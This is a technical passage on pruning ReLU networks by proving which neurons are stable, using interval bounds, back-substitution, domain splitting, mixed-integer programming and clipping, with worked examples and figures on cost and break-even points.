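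Training also affects the outcome. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 to 500 neurons on deliberately altered images, with a penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights. More than 40% of the hidden neurons in these networks were off for every valid input. Mao and colleagues report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks that researchers usually test, when inputs are limited to the small boxes typical of those tests.

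### Effects that cancel in later layers

Later layers can cancel a neuron's variation, as in the network of Lahav and Katz whose output stays at 12. They call a neuron k-forward-redundant if replacing it changes nothing beyond the next k layers, counting weighted sums and activation functions as separate layers.

Suppose that h₃ from the example network, which is unstable and varies from 0 to 1, feeds three neurons in another network:

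p = ReLU(h₃ − 0.5)

q = ReLU(0.5 − h₃)

r = ReLU(h₃)

Let the output be p − q − r. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so p − q = h₃ − 0.5. Since h₃ is never negative, r = h₃, and

p − q − r = h₃ − 0.5 − h₃ = −0.5

The output is constant. Replacing h₃ with 0 changes the three weighted sums and the three ReLU outputs after it, but not the final sum, so h₃ is 2-forward-redundant. However, the influence-bound method adds the absolute values of the three paths, which gives a bound of 3 on how much the output could change when h₃ changes by 1.

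Here an exact range for the output would at least reveal that it is constant. In general, even the exact ranges of all neurons and outputs are not enough. Add a neuron t that varies from 0 to 1 and depends on a separate input, and give the network two outputs:

first output: p − q − r + t = t − 0.5

second output: p − q = h₃ − 0.5

Both outputs range from −0.5 to 0.5 and use the same hidden neurons with the same ranges, but h₃ has no effect on the first output and determines the second. A rule based only on ranges therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the original and edited networks compute the same function, a problem that is coNP-complete in general.

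Folding stable neurons can expose some cancellations, but here it removes only r, because p and q are both unstable.

### Smooth activations and attention

Exact deletion of inactive neurons relies on ReLU returning 0 for every negative input. Many language models instead use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU returns small negative numbers for negative inputs and is exactly 0 only at x = 0.

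If the neuron h₂ used GELU, its outputs would lie between −0.159 and −0.004 for pre-activations from −3 to −1, so deleting it would no longer be exact. Replacing its output with the midpoint, −0.081, could change the next pre-activation by up to 0.077. The connections into h₂ would also have some influence, because the slope of GELU between −3 and −1 is as steep as −0.13, while the slope of ReLU there is 0. The difference hardly matters farther below zero. At −6, GELU returns about −0.000000006, so a neuron whose pre-activation always stays below −6 can be removed at almost any tolerance.

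GELU decreases before it increases, so applying it to the two ends of a range doesn't always bound its output. For the range −2 to 0, the ends give −0.046 and 0, but GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75. Its slope can reach 1.13, so an influence bound has to use 1.13 where it would use 1 for ReLU.

Attention is harder to bound tightly. It is the part of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that lets each position in a text use information from the others. The network computes a score for each position by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average other values that also depend on the input. At each of these steps, interval arithmetic loses information about which values occur together.

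If two positions have scores s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, the softmax weight of the first, e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂), lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and so does the weight of the second. If the value at both positions is 10, their weighted average is always 10, but interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent and gives 5.4 to 14.6. Bounding the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately gives even wider bounds, because each weight then ranges from 0.18 to 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. Softmax also never returns exactly 0, so one position's attention to another cannot be stably inactive in the way a ReLU neuron can.

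Work on compact proofs gives some measure of how quickly such errors grow. A compact proof is a guarantee about a network's accuracy that takes much less computation than running the network on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that return the largest of K numbers. They tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require an understanding of how the network worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The paper describes a key challenge as "compounding structureless errors", which follow no pattern a proof could exploit and grow as the proof combines them.

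*Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), a presentation of the same work, gives an example with four input numbers. One step of the proof requires the largest difference between two entries in the same row of a product of matrices. Calculating the product first gives about 1.8, and using twice its largest absolute entry as the bound gives about 2.0. Bounding the product one matrix at a time gives about 97, which is 54 times too large. This is the same loss as in |W₂| · |W₁|, and it occurred in a very small network. The presentation lists errors that grow exponentially with the number of layers as an open problem. Exact pruning with plain intervals is therefore unlikely to work in a large language model, and approximate pruning would need a far more precise way to bound the errors.

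### What intervals can represent exactly

The same function can have loose or exact interval bounds depending on how the network computes it. Consider a function that returns x between 0 and 1, returns 0 below that range and 1 above it. Two networks for it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic on the first network subtracts the range 0 to 1 from the range 0 to 2 and gets −1 to 2. In the second network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, the next pre-activation between −1 and 1, and its ReLU between 0 and 1. The resulting output bounds are 0 to 1, which is the exact range. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) combines steps like those in the second network to prove that every function of one variable that is made of finitely many straight pieces and never switches between increasing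 and decreasing has a ReLU network with exact interval bounds.

This fails for functions that rise and then fall. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a classifier with one input that has to return a negative number at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. The ideal classifier has the right sign up to a distance of 1 from each point. A simple network achieves this:

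1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, its true minimum is 0.4. Interval arithmetic subtracts 0.6 twice and gets −0.2, so it cannot prove that the sign is right. The same problem occurs at g₁, where h₃ + h₄ also forms an absolute value.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network, of any size or layout, can avoid the problem. They show that if a network returns the same value at two inputs, some box strictly between those inputs has a computed output range that includes that value. Any ideal classifier must be 0 at −1 and 1, because its sign changes there, so some box strictly between −1 and 1 has a computed range that includes 0. The true outputs in this box are all positive, but the computed range does not prove it.

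Networks with one hidden layer have a stronger limitation. If points spaced 2 apart have alternating signs and there are at least 2/α + 5 of them, no such network can have interval proofs for a radius of α around every point. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough. Networks that classify all the points correctly exist in every case, but they lack interval proofs for at least some of the points.

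With more than one input, the limitation extends to better methods. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for the larger of two numbers, max(x, y), has exact bounds under any method that encloses each ReLU separately with straight lines. For the network y + ReLU(x − y), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the difference x − y lies between −1 and 1. The lowest straight line that stays above ReLU on that range is (x − y + 1)/2, and so

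y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

Plain intervals give an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1. A person can easily find the true maximum because max(x, y) never decreases as either input rises. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes methods that treat neurons individually as inherently limited because of this kind of gap, and instead bounds a few selected neurons jointly.

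A more favourable result seems at first to contradict these. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any positive tolerance, some network approximates the function and, for every box of inputs, has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. It extends an earlier proof for ReLU to most common activation functions. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

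There is no contradiction, because the tolerance can be small but never zero. In the three-point example, the ideal classifier approaches 0 near −1 and 1, where any positive tolerance makes the sign uncertain. The size of Wang and colleagues' construction also grows exponentially with the domain, and they prove that no efficient construction exists under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

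Both the negative results and the positive one have limited bearing on pruning, because they concern the best network that could be built for a function, whereas pruning starts with a trained network. Replacing that network with an exponentially larger one to get tight intervals would defeat the purpose. But the two networks above, which compute the same function, show that some looseness comes from the layout alone. This is why exact deletions and folding can narrow the ranges computed afterwards.

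### Finding the cause in a given network

To find out how much of a computed range is excess, one can run the network on many inputs from the domain and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The true range contains every recorded value and lies inside the computed range, so the two together enclose it from both sides. A fine grid of inputs for the example network, including the corners, gives the following result:

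| Value | Computed range | Range on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| pre-activation of g₁ | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| pre-activation of g₂ | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| pre-activation of g₃ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| y₁ | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| margin y₁ − y₂ | −0.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

If a neuron's recorded values include both signs, as for h₃ and h₄, the neuron switches, and only a smaller domain can make it stable. If the recorded values all have the same sign but the computed range includes both, as for g₁, a narrower bound may show that the neuron is stable. We can therefore use the sample to choose candidates for a more precise method, but not to justify a deletion.

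Random sampling underestimates a neuron's range when there are many inputs. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer with 784 weights of absolute value 0.03 and pixels between 0 and 1. Its true range extends 784 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 11.8 to each side of the centre. For random pixels, the standard deviation is only 0.03 × √(784/12) = 0.24, and even 10,000 random images will rarely produce a value more than 1.2 from the centre. The bound would look about ten times too wide, although it is exact. A better sample includes real images and the corners of the input box where first-layer neurons reach their bounds. It also helps to search for extremes by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that raises a neuron's value. The first hidden layer is a useful check on the sample because its bounds are exact, so any gap there comes from the sample.

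Counting the unstable neurons in each layer helps identify why the bounds are too wide. Interval bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, so every unstable neuron there does switch between active and inactive somewhere in the domain. If that layer has many unstable neurons, the domain is probably too large. If it has few but the count rises steeply in later layers, and few neurons switch in the recorded values, the likely cause is that the bounds ignore dependencies between neurons, which adds more error with each layer.

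The tightness measure of Mao and colleagues gives a more direct estimate near a particular input. It holds every neuron in the state it has for that input, so the network becomes a series of weighted sums. It then compares the absolute value of the product of all the layers' weight matrices with the product of their absolute values, which for two layers means comparing |W₂W₁| with |W₂| · |W₁|. For a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact tightness for pixel changes up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1. It is less informative for a global domain, where most neurons change state.

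Not every unstable neuron is equally far from being stable. Lahav and Katz calculate how well a straight line can replace ReLU on a range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The best line has a maximum error of

−l × u / (2 × (u − l))

The error is 0.25 for h₃, whose range is −1 to 1, and 0.19 for g₁, whose computed range is −1.5 to 0.5. A neuron with a range of −10 to 0.01 has an error of only 0.005, so one could treat it as a plain weighted sum with little loss of accuracy, even though the bounds do not prove it stable.

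## Narrower bounds and what they cost

In the example network, g₁ never switches on, but interval bound propagation keeps it because the computed range for the neuron includes both positive and negative values. Several methods can prove that g₁ is always off. They differ in how much they record about which values occur together. Recording more takes more computation, so it makes sense to start with the method that needs the least and apply the others only to the neurons it leaves undecided.

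### Back-substitution

Interval bound propagation substitutes numeric bounds at every layer. Back-substitution instead writes a neuron's pre-activation as a formula in terms of the previous layer, then rewrites that formula one layer further back at a time until it reaches the inputs. It substitutes numbers only at that point, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel first.

Weighted sums and stable ReLU neurons pose no difficulty, because one can substitute them exactly. For an unstable neuron with a pre-activation z between l and u, the method encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

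αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum, one replaces each unstable neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each one with a negative weight by its lower line. No replacement can lower the total, so the result is a sound upper bound. A lower bound uses the lower line for positive weights and the upper line for negative weights.

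Both h₃ and h₄ have pre-activations between −1 and 1, so

h₃ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₄ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

h₃ + h₄ ≤ 1

The inputs cancel in the sum, so the pre-activation of g₁ is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which means g₁ is always off.

With y₁ as the chosen output, one can now delete the five useless connections identified earlier, including the two into h₄, which leaves seven of the 12. The neurons h₁ and g₂ are always on, and folding them gives

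y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

This version has five connections. Two lead into h₃, one leads out of it, and two go from the inputs straight to y₁.

The same method improves the proven margin. With g₁ gone, y₁ − y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 + h₃ − h₄, and intervals give it a minimum of −0.5. Replacing h₃ by its lower line and h₄ by its upper line gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ (1.5 + α)x₁ + (0.5 − α)x₂

For α = 0 the minimum is 0. For α = 1 it is −0.5, no better than with intervals. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor choice only loosens the bound. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient descent, but no slope gives a proven minimum above 0 here. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the upper line for h₄ has the value 0.5 although h₄ itself is 0, and this error accounts for the whole gap to the true minimum of 0.5. A proven margin of 0 still provides no budget for approximate deletions.

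The lines also depend on l and u, so a narrower range in one layer brings them closer to the curve and narrows the ranges in later layers. Intervals give an upper bound of 5 on y₁, whose true maximum is 3. A single back-substitution from the output, using the interval range of g₁, lowers the bound to 4. Proving that g₁ is off before back-substituting lowers it to 3.5.

### How Luna limits the work

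Back-substitution takes far more computation than intervals, because each neuron needs its own formula in terms of all the inputs. In the 784–800–800–10 classifier, the formulas for the second hidden layer require multiplying an 800 × 800 matrix by an 800 × 784 matrix, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds. This takes about a billion multiplications, compared with 2.6 million to compute interval ranges for the whole network.

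Luna, a program LeCates and Wu presented in 2026, avoids much of this work by back-substituting only from neurons that interval ranges leave unstable. If 100 of the 800 neurons in the second hidden layer were unstable, computing their formulas would take about 125 million multiplications. To bound a margin, Luna adds a layer that subtracts one score from the other and works back from there, which lets shared terms cancel.

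Back-substitution can sometimes narrow the range of a stable neuron, although LeCates and Wu skip these neurons on the grounds that it cannot. The substitution for a stable ReLU is exact, but its interval range may still be too wide. In the example, g₂ is always on and has an interval range of 1 to 4, which back-substitution narrows to 1 to 3.5. Skipping g₂ does not miss any exact deletions, because g₂ is already known to be always on, but the narrower range would lower the influence bound of its connection to y₁ from 1.5 to 1.25.

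Luna can also optimise the slopes, separately for the lower and upper bounds because the best slopes usually differ. It repeats the full back-substitution at every step. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used program for α-CROWN, allowing each program 20 steps and 300 seconds per problem. On ordinary processors, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks took Luna 1.4 seconds on average. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters took 45 seconds, or 13 seconds on a graphics processor. On most benchmarks, the two programs produced output ranges of nearly the same width. The comparison measured the time needed to compute narrower ranges but did not count stable neurons, so it does not show how many deletions those ranges would allow.

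REDNet's small gain from α-CROWN suggests that the extra steps may improve pruning only slightly. One can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

### Splitting the domain

Intervals lose less information when the input ranges are small. One can therefore divide the domain into boxes and compute interval ranges in each. Halving the range of both inputs in the example produces four boxes:

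| x₁ | x₂ | Range of h₃ | Range of h₄ | Largest pre-activation of g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 |

Plain intervals now prove that g₁ is off in every box. The boxes cover the whole domain, so one can delete g₁ from the original network. A neuron that is off in only some of the boxes, such as h₄, has to stay in a network for the whole domain, but a separate network for each of those boxes can omit it. In the two middle boxes every neuron is stable, and y₁ is 2x₁ + 1 in one and x₁ + x₂ + 1 in the other.

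Splitting also combines well with back-substitution. With intervals alone, the lowest margin across the four boxes is 0, the same bound that back-substitution gives for the whole domain. Using back-substitution inside each box raises the lowest margin to 0.25, which proves that the first class always wins.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range gives 2 boxes for one input, 32 for five and 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Splitting the ranges of only a few pixels barely narrows the bounds. If a neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights of absolute value 0.03, its pre-activation range is 23.5 wide, and halving one pixel's range narrows it by 0.015. Lahav and Katz suggest splitting the values of a small intermediate layer instead, but they have not tested this.

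### Exact ranges from mixed-integer programming

To obtain exact ranges, one can describe the network as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a switch s, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For h₃ the constraints are

x₁ − x₂ = h₃ − n₃

0 ≤ h₃ ≤ s₃

0 ≤ n₃ ≤ 1 − s₃

s₃ = 0 or s₃ = 1

Here n₃ is the size of the negative part of the pre-activation. If s₃ = 1, then n₃ must be 0, so h₃ equals x₁ − x₂, which cannot be negative. If s₃ = 0, then h₃ must be 0, so x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive. For a general range from l to u, the limits become h ≤ u × s and n ≤ −l × (1 − s). Serra and colleagues get these limits from interval arithmetic, so even the exact method starts with interval ranges.

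Maximising the pre-activation of g₁ now means checking four combinations of s₃ and s₄. If exactly one switch is on, the maximum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If both are on, x₁ must equal x₂, so h₃ and h₄ are 0 and the result is −1.5. If both are off, the result is also −1.5. The exact maximum is therefore −0.5.

Trying every combination would be hopeless in a large network, so a solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating the switch from the constraints then gives

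h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the upper line from back-substitution. If the relaxed problem does not settle the question, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solves both versions, and discards any branch whose bound rules out a better answer. This still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### One search for all stable neurons

The direct way to find every stable neuron is to minimise and maximise each pre-activation, which means solving 3,200 optimisation problems for 1,600 hidden neurons. Serra and colleagues replaced them with a single search. It uses the fact that two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off, whereas proving it stable requires showing that every possible input leaves it in the same state.

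They first run the training images through the network and record which states each neuron takes. A neuron seen both on and off is unstable and needs no further work. For the others, the solver looks for an input that produces as many unseen states as possible:

maximise Σ s(i) over neurons never seen on + Σ (1 − s(j)) over neurons never seen off

Whenever the solver finds an input that produces new states, the program crosses those states off and continues. When the solver proves that the maximum is 0, no valid input can produce any of the remaining states, so every neuron left on the list is stable.

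In the example network, h₃ and h₄ are each on for one of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and off for the other. For both inputs, h₁, g₂ and g₃ are on, and h₂ and g₁ are off. That leaves five states unseen, and one proof that the maximum is 0 settles all of them, whereas the direct method would solve 14 problems.

The training images only save time and cannot cause a wrong deletion, because the proof covers the whole input domain. In classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this first step made the search 3.2 times faster at the median. The complete program's median speedup over the 2020 method of Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam was 83 times on MNIST, 137 times on CIFAR-100 and 183 times on CIFAR-10.

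The program removed almost nothing unless training included a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. With a penalty that left accuracy unchanged, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it removed up to 56% of the connections with a penalty that didn't reduce accuracy. For MNIST classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, one penalty setting gave an average accuracy of 97.91%, compared with 97.92% without the penalty. With that setting, the search took 3.5 seconds, and the program removed 18% of the neurons and 31% of the connections.

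Running times rose steeply for larger networks. Serra and colleagues kept adding layers or doubling the width until most MNIST runs exceeded three hours. Their largest classifiers had five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800. Their averages exclude runs that timed out, and so describe the easier cases.

If a single search over all the neurons runs out of time while a maximum of at least 1 is still possible, it has not proved that any particular neuron is stable. Searching separately for each neuron takes longer overall, but a search that stops early still returns a sound bound, which may be enough to determine whether that neuron is stable.

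### Bounds, simulation and verification

Lahav and Katz bound each neuron in a separate search. Their method has three steps before any approximation:

1. A mixed-integer solver bounds each neuron, with a limit of ten seconds per problem. The program removes every neuron that these bounds prove stable.
2. The program runs the network on 100,000 random inputs. Any neuron that it sees both on and off is unstable, but it remains a candidate, because removing it may still leave the winning class unchanged.
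3. Marabou, a verifier, checks whether the undecided neurons are stable and whether any unstable ones are removable anyway, with a limit of four hours per question.

To test whether a neuron is always off, the verifier searches for an input that makes the neuron's pre-activation positive, which involves only the part of the network before that neuron. To test whether removing an unstable neuron would leave the output unchanged, the program duplicates the network from that neuron onwards, replaces the neuron in one copy, and searches for an input that makes the outputs differ. For a classifier, it searches instead for an input that the two copies classify differently. These comparisons can reveal neurons whose effects cancel later in the network.

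Lahav and Katz tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They proved that 4.2% of the neurons were stable over the whole input domain, and nearly all of these were always off.

They then halved the range of each input three times, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. On average over all the boxes, the solver's bounds alone proved 67.3% of the neurons stable. They ran the later steps on only 50 randomly chosen boxes, which gave the 70.2% average mentioned earlier.

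In that sample, bounds proved that 68.5% of the neurons were stable, and simulation showed that another 26.4% were unstable. The verifier checked the remaining 5.1% and proved stability for 1.7%. A program that removes only stable neurons could therefore omit the verifier and remove slightly fewer neurons. The paper describes the 68.5% as a share of the stable neurons, but its other figures fit only if it is a share of all neurons.

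In total, the method removed 82.5% of the neurons in the sampled boxes. This includes 12.3% whose removal preserves the winning class but may change the scores. Since these removals can interact, the program used simulations to assemble a set of neurons that seemed safe to remove together, then checked the whole set with the verifier. The check succeeded in 75% of the boxes. The verifier ran out of time on another 7.2% of the neurons, some of which may also be removable.

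The results behind these averages varied widely between boxes. In some boxes, the method removed every hidden neuron, which reduced the network to a single weighted sum for each output, while in another it removed only 58%. Computing a lower and an upper bound for each of 300 neurons in every box could take up to 19.7 million solver runs. That may be worthwhile for a small network that will run many times, but it would be hard to justify for a single analysis.

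### Replacing an unstable neuron by a line

Lahav and Katz can also remove an unstable neuron at the price of an error. They replace its ReLU by the straight line

u/(u − l) × z − l × u/(2(u − l))

This line is parallel to the upper line from back-substitution and lies halfway between that line and the origin. It reaches the maximum error given earlier at z = 0 and at both ends of the range. For h₃, the line is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.25 and that error is 0.25. Inserting it into the reduced formula for y₁ gives

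y₁ ≈ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.25

The output now uses only two connections and is wrong by at most 0.25. Replacing h₃ with the constant 0.5 would also leave two connections after folding, but the error could reach 0.5. A line is more accurate because it varies with the inputs.

When the program replaces several neurons, their errors spread through the later layers. Lahav and Katz add each neuron's own error to the error that reaches it from earlier layers, then multiply by the absolute values of the outgoing weights. On the collision-avoidance networks, over the whole input domain, they allowed three different errors per neuron:

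| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 4.0% | 0 |
| Always off or always on | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also lines with an error up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also lines with an error up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also lines with an error up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Loosening the tolerance to 0.01 removed about two more neurons per network than exact pruning, but raised the error bound to 525.1. The actual error may be much smaller, and Lahav and Katz concede that their bounds are far from tight. One avoidable cause is that the formula in their appendix counts each line's own error twice. The formula is still sound, but removing the duplicate would lower the bound. Even so, a tolerance for individual neurons is a poor predictor of the error at the output, so it is safer to limit the output error directly.

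### Using the decision as a constraint

All the methods so far bound a neuron's activation over every input in the domain. The ranges can be narrower if they only cover the inputs that lead to a particular decision, which are called the preimage of that decision.

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) describes a way to do this called validity interval analysis. It gives every neuron, including the outputs, a range. For two neighbouring layers, the ranges of the later neurons become limits on weighted sums of the earlier ones. A linear program (an optimisation with only weighted sums and inequalities) then finds the smallest and largest value of each neuron under all these limits. The forward phase narrows the ranges of the later layer, and the backward phase narrows those of the earlier layer. Repeating both phases carries information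 from the outputs to the inputs and back, and the ranges never widen.

Suppose that the example network raises an alarm when y₂ is at least 0.8. Since y₂ = h₄ + 0.5, an alarm requires h₄ ≥ 0.3, and therefore

x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.3

The backward phase narrows x₁ to between 0 and 0.7, and x₂ to between 0.3 and 1. The forward phase finds that x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.3, so h₃ is off for every input that raises the alarm. For those inputs, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.

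This formula holds only for inputs that raise the alarm. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, there is no alarm and the original y₁ is 3, but the reduced formula gives 2. One therefore has to run the original network before using the reduced one. The restriction is a particular problem for a robustness proof, which has to consider nearby inputs that might change the decision, because a network valid only for the original decision can't be used for inputs that change it.

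Thrun avoided this problem by constraining the output to the opposite decision. If the ranges then become inconsistent, no input in the box can produce that decision. He used the method to prove rules about a network that modelled a robot arm. One rule was that the arm was safe whenever its second joint angle was at most 90.5° and its third at most 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of the possible configurations. Within that region, the other three angles could not change the decision, although they could still change the output value.

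Covering the whole domain was much harder. Eleven rules covered half of the possible configurations on average, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because regions near the boundary between safe and unsafe need smaller and smaller boxes. Thrun also acknowledges that the calculation has to solve many linear programs, and that it makes the ranges wider than necessary by handling each layer of weights separately. In the example, without an output constraint, it could not prove that g₁ is off, because the relation between h₃ and h₄ comes from the layer before them and the calculation uses only their separate ranges to bound g₁.

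### Clipping the domain

In 2025, *Clip-and-Verify* combined constraints of this kind with back-substitution and replaced the linear programs with faster calculations. It can use a constraint in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint. Complete clipping leaves the box unchanged and uses the constraint directly to narrow a neuron's range.

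For the alarm constraint, relaxed clipping gives the same input ranges as above, 0 to 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 to 1 for x₂. Over this smaller box, x₁ − x₂ can still reach 0.4, so h₃ looks unstable. That maximum occurs at (0.7, 0.3), one of the inputs in the box that do not satisfy the constraint.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint in the calculation. For every input that raises the alarm, x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 is zero or negative, so subtracting β times this quantity, for any β ≥ 0, cannot lower the result:

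x₁ − x₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)

At β = 1 the inputs cancel and the bound is −0.3, which proves that h₃ is off. In general, the best β is either 0 or a value at which one input's coefficient becomes zero, so the program can sort these values and find the best one in time proportional to n log n for n inputs. If there are several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round of this calculation took 0.0028 seconds, while a standard linear-programming solver limited to ten steps took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

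The program obtains its constraints from work that the verifier has already done. Back-substitution proved that the example's margin is at least 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The margin is therefore positive wherever this expression is positive, and only inputs with

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0

need further study. Clipping reduces the box to the single point x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the margin is 0.5. This proves that the first class always wins, without any splitting.

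A deletion found after this step would be valid only at that point, because clipping has removed the inputs where the property is already proved. Constraints from splitting a neuron are more useful for pruning, because the two cases cover the whole domain. If h₃ is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and h₄ must be off. If h₃ is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and h₄ passes on x₂ − x₁ unchanged. In both cases g₁ is off, so deleting it is valid everywhere. The margin is also 2x₁ + 0.5 in both, so its exact minimum of 0.5 follows from two cases instead of four boxes.

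The next table shows the effect of clipping on three benchmarks from the verification competition. Sub-problems are in millions, and time is the total for the properties that the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Sub-problems without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 7.2 | 2.6 (150 s) | 1.5 (169 s) |
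| nn4sys | 4.4 | 2.3 (1,166 s) | 2.1 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always left the fewest sub-problems, but it took longer on two of the three benchmarks because each sub-problem needed more work. On nn4sys, it removed few additional sub-problems and more than doubled the time. But it finished a hard stability proof about a simulated quadrotor in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and the verifier without clipping both exceeded the three-day limit.

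### When to stop

If every remaining neuron is on for some inputs sampled from the domain and off for others, narrower ranges cannot make any more neurons provably stable over that domain, though they may still lower the influence bounds.

| Method | What it captures | Cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | The separate range of each neuron | About two ordinary runs of the network | When a sample shows every unstable neuron both on and off |
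| Back-substitution | Cancellation between terms that share inputs | One backward calculation for each unstable neuron | When another layer of narrower ranges stabilises no more neurons |
| Optimised slopes | The best lower line for each unstable neuron | A full back-substitution at every step | When the ranges hardly change between steps |
| Splitting the inputs | Dependence that intervals lose in large boxes | Twice as many boxes for each halved input | After a few splits, unless the network has very few inputs |
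| Mixed-integer programming | The exact range of each neuron | Exponential in the number of unstable neurons at worst | At a fixed time limit for each neuron |
| Validity interval analysis | The inputs that can produce one decision | Several linear programs for each neuron | When the ranges stop shrinking |
| Clipping | Constraints from the output or from splitting neurons | A sort for each constraint and neuron, or less with relaxed clipping | When the added work takes longer than the sub-problems it saves |

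## What the smaller network saves when single inputs are studied

Pruning once and then studying many inputs on the smaller network saves time if the total time saved across those analyses exceeds the time spent pruning.

### The break-even number

Let P be the time it takes to compute the ranges and build the smaller network. Let t be the average time for one analysis on the original network and t′ the average on the smaller one. For N analyses, the total times are

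original network: N × t

pruned network: P + N × t′

The pruned network is faster overall when

N > P/(t − t′)

In the example network, computing interval bounds uses each of the 17 weights twice, which takes 34 multiplications. The reduced formula for y₁, x₁ + x₂ + 1 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has five connections and takes 10 multiplications, so each analysis of y₁ saves 24. If finding the formula took 100 multiplications, the break-even number would be 100/24 ≈ 4.2, so pruning would reduce the total number of multiplications if at least five inputs were analyzed.

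Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give query times for networks of different sizes. For a classifier of German traffic signs (the GTSRB collection), a verification query took 15.68 seconds on average with 90% of the neurons and 9.27 seconds with 50%. If pruning took 600 seconds and gave the same saving of 6.41 seconds per query, it would take 94 queries to recover the pruning time. For an MNIST classifier, the same change in size saved only 0.07 seconds per query, which raises that number to about 8,600. These times come from networks with merged neurons, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of exact pruning.

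A single input can require many queries. Explaining one traffic-sign image can take 1,024, one for each pixel, so in the first case the smaller network would make up the time spent on pruning within a tenth of one explanation. In the second case, with 784 queries per image, this would take 11 images.

### Wide and narrow domains

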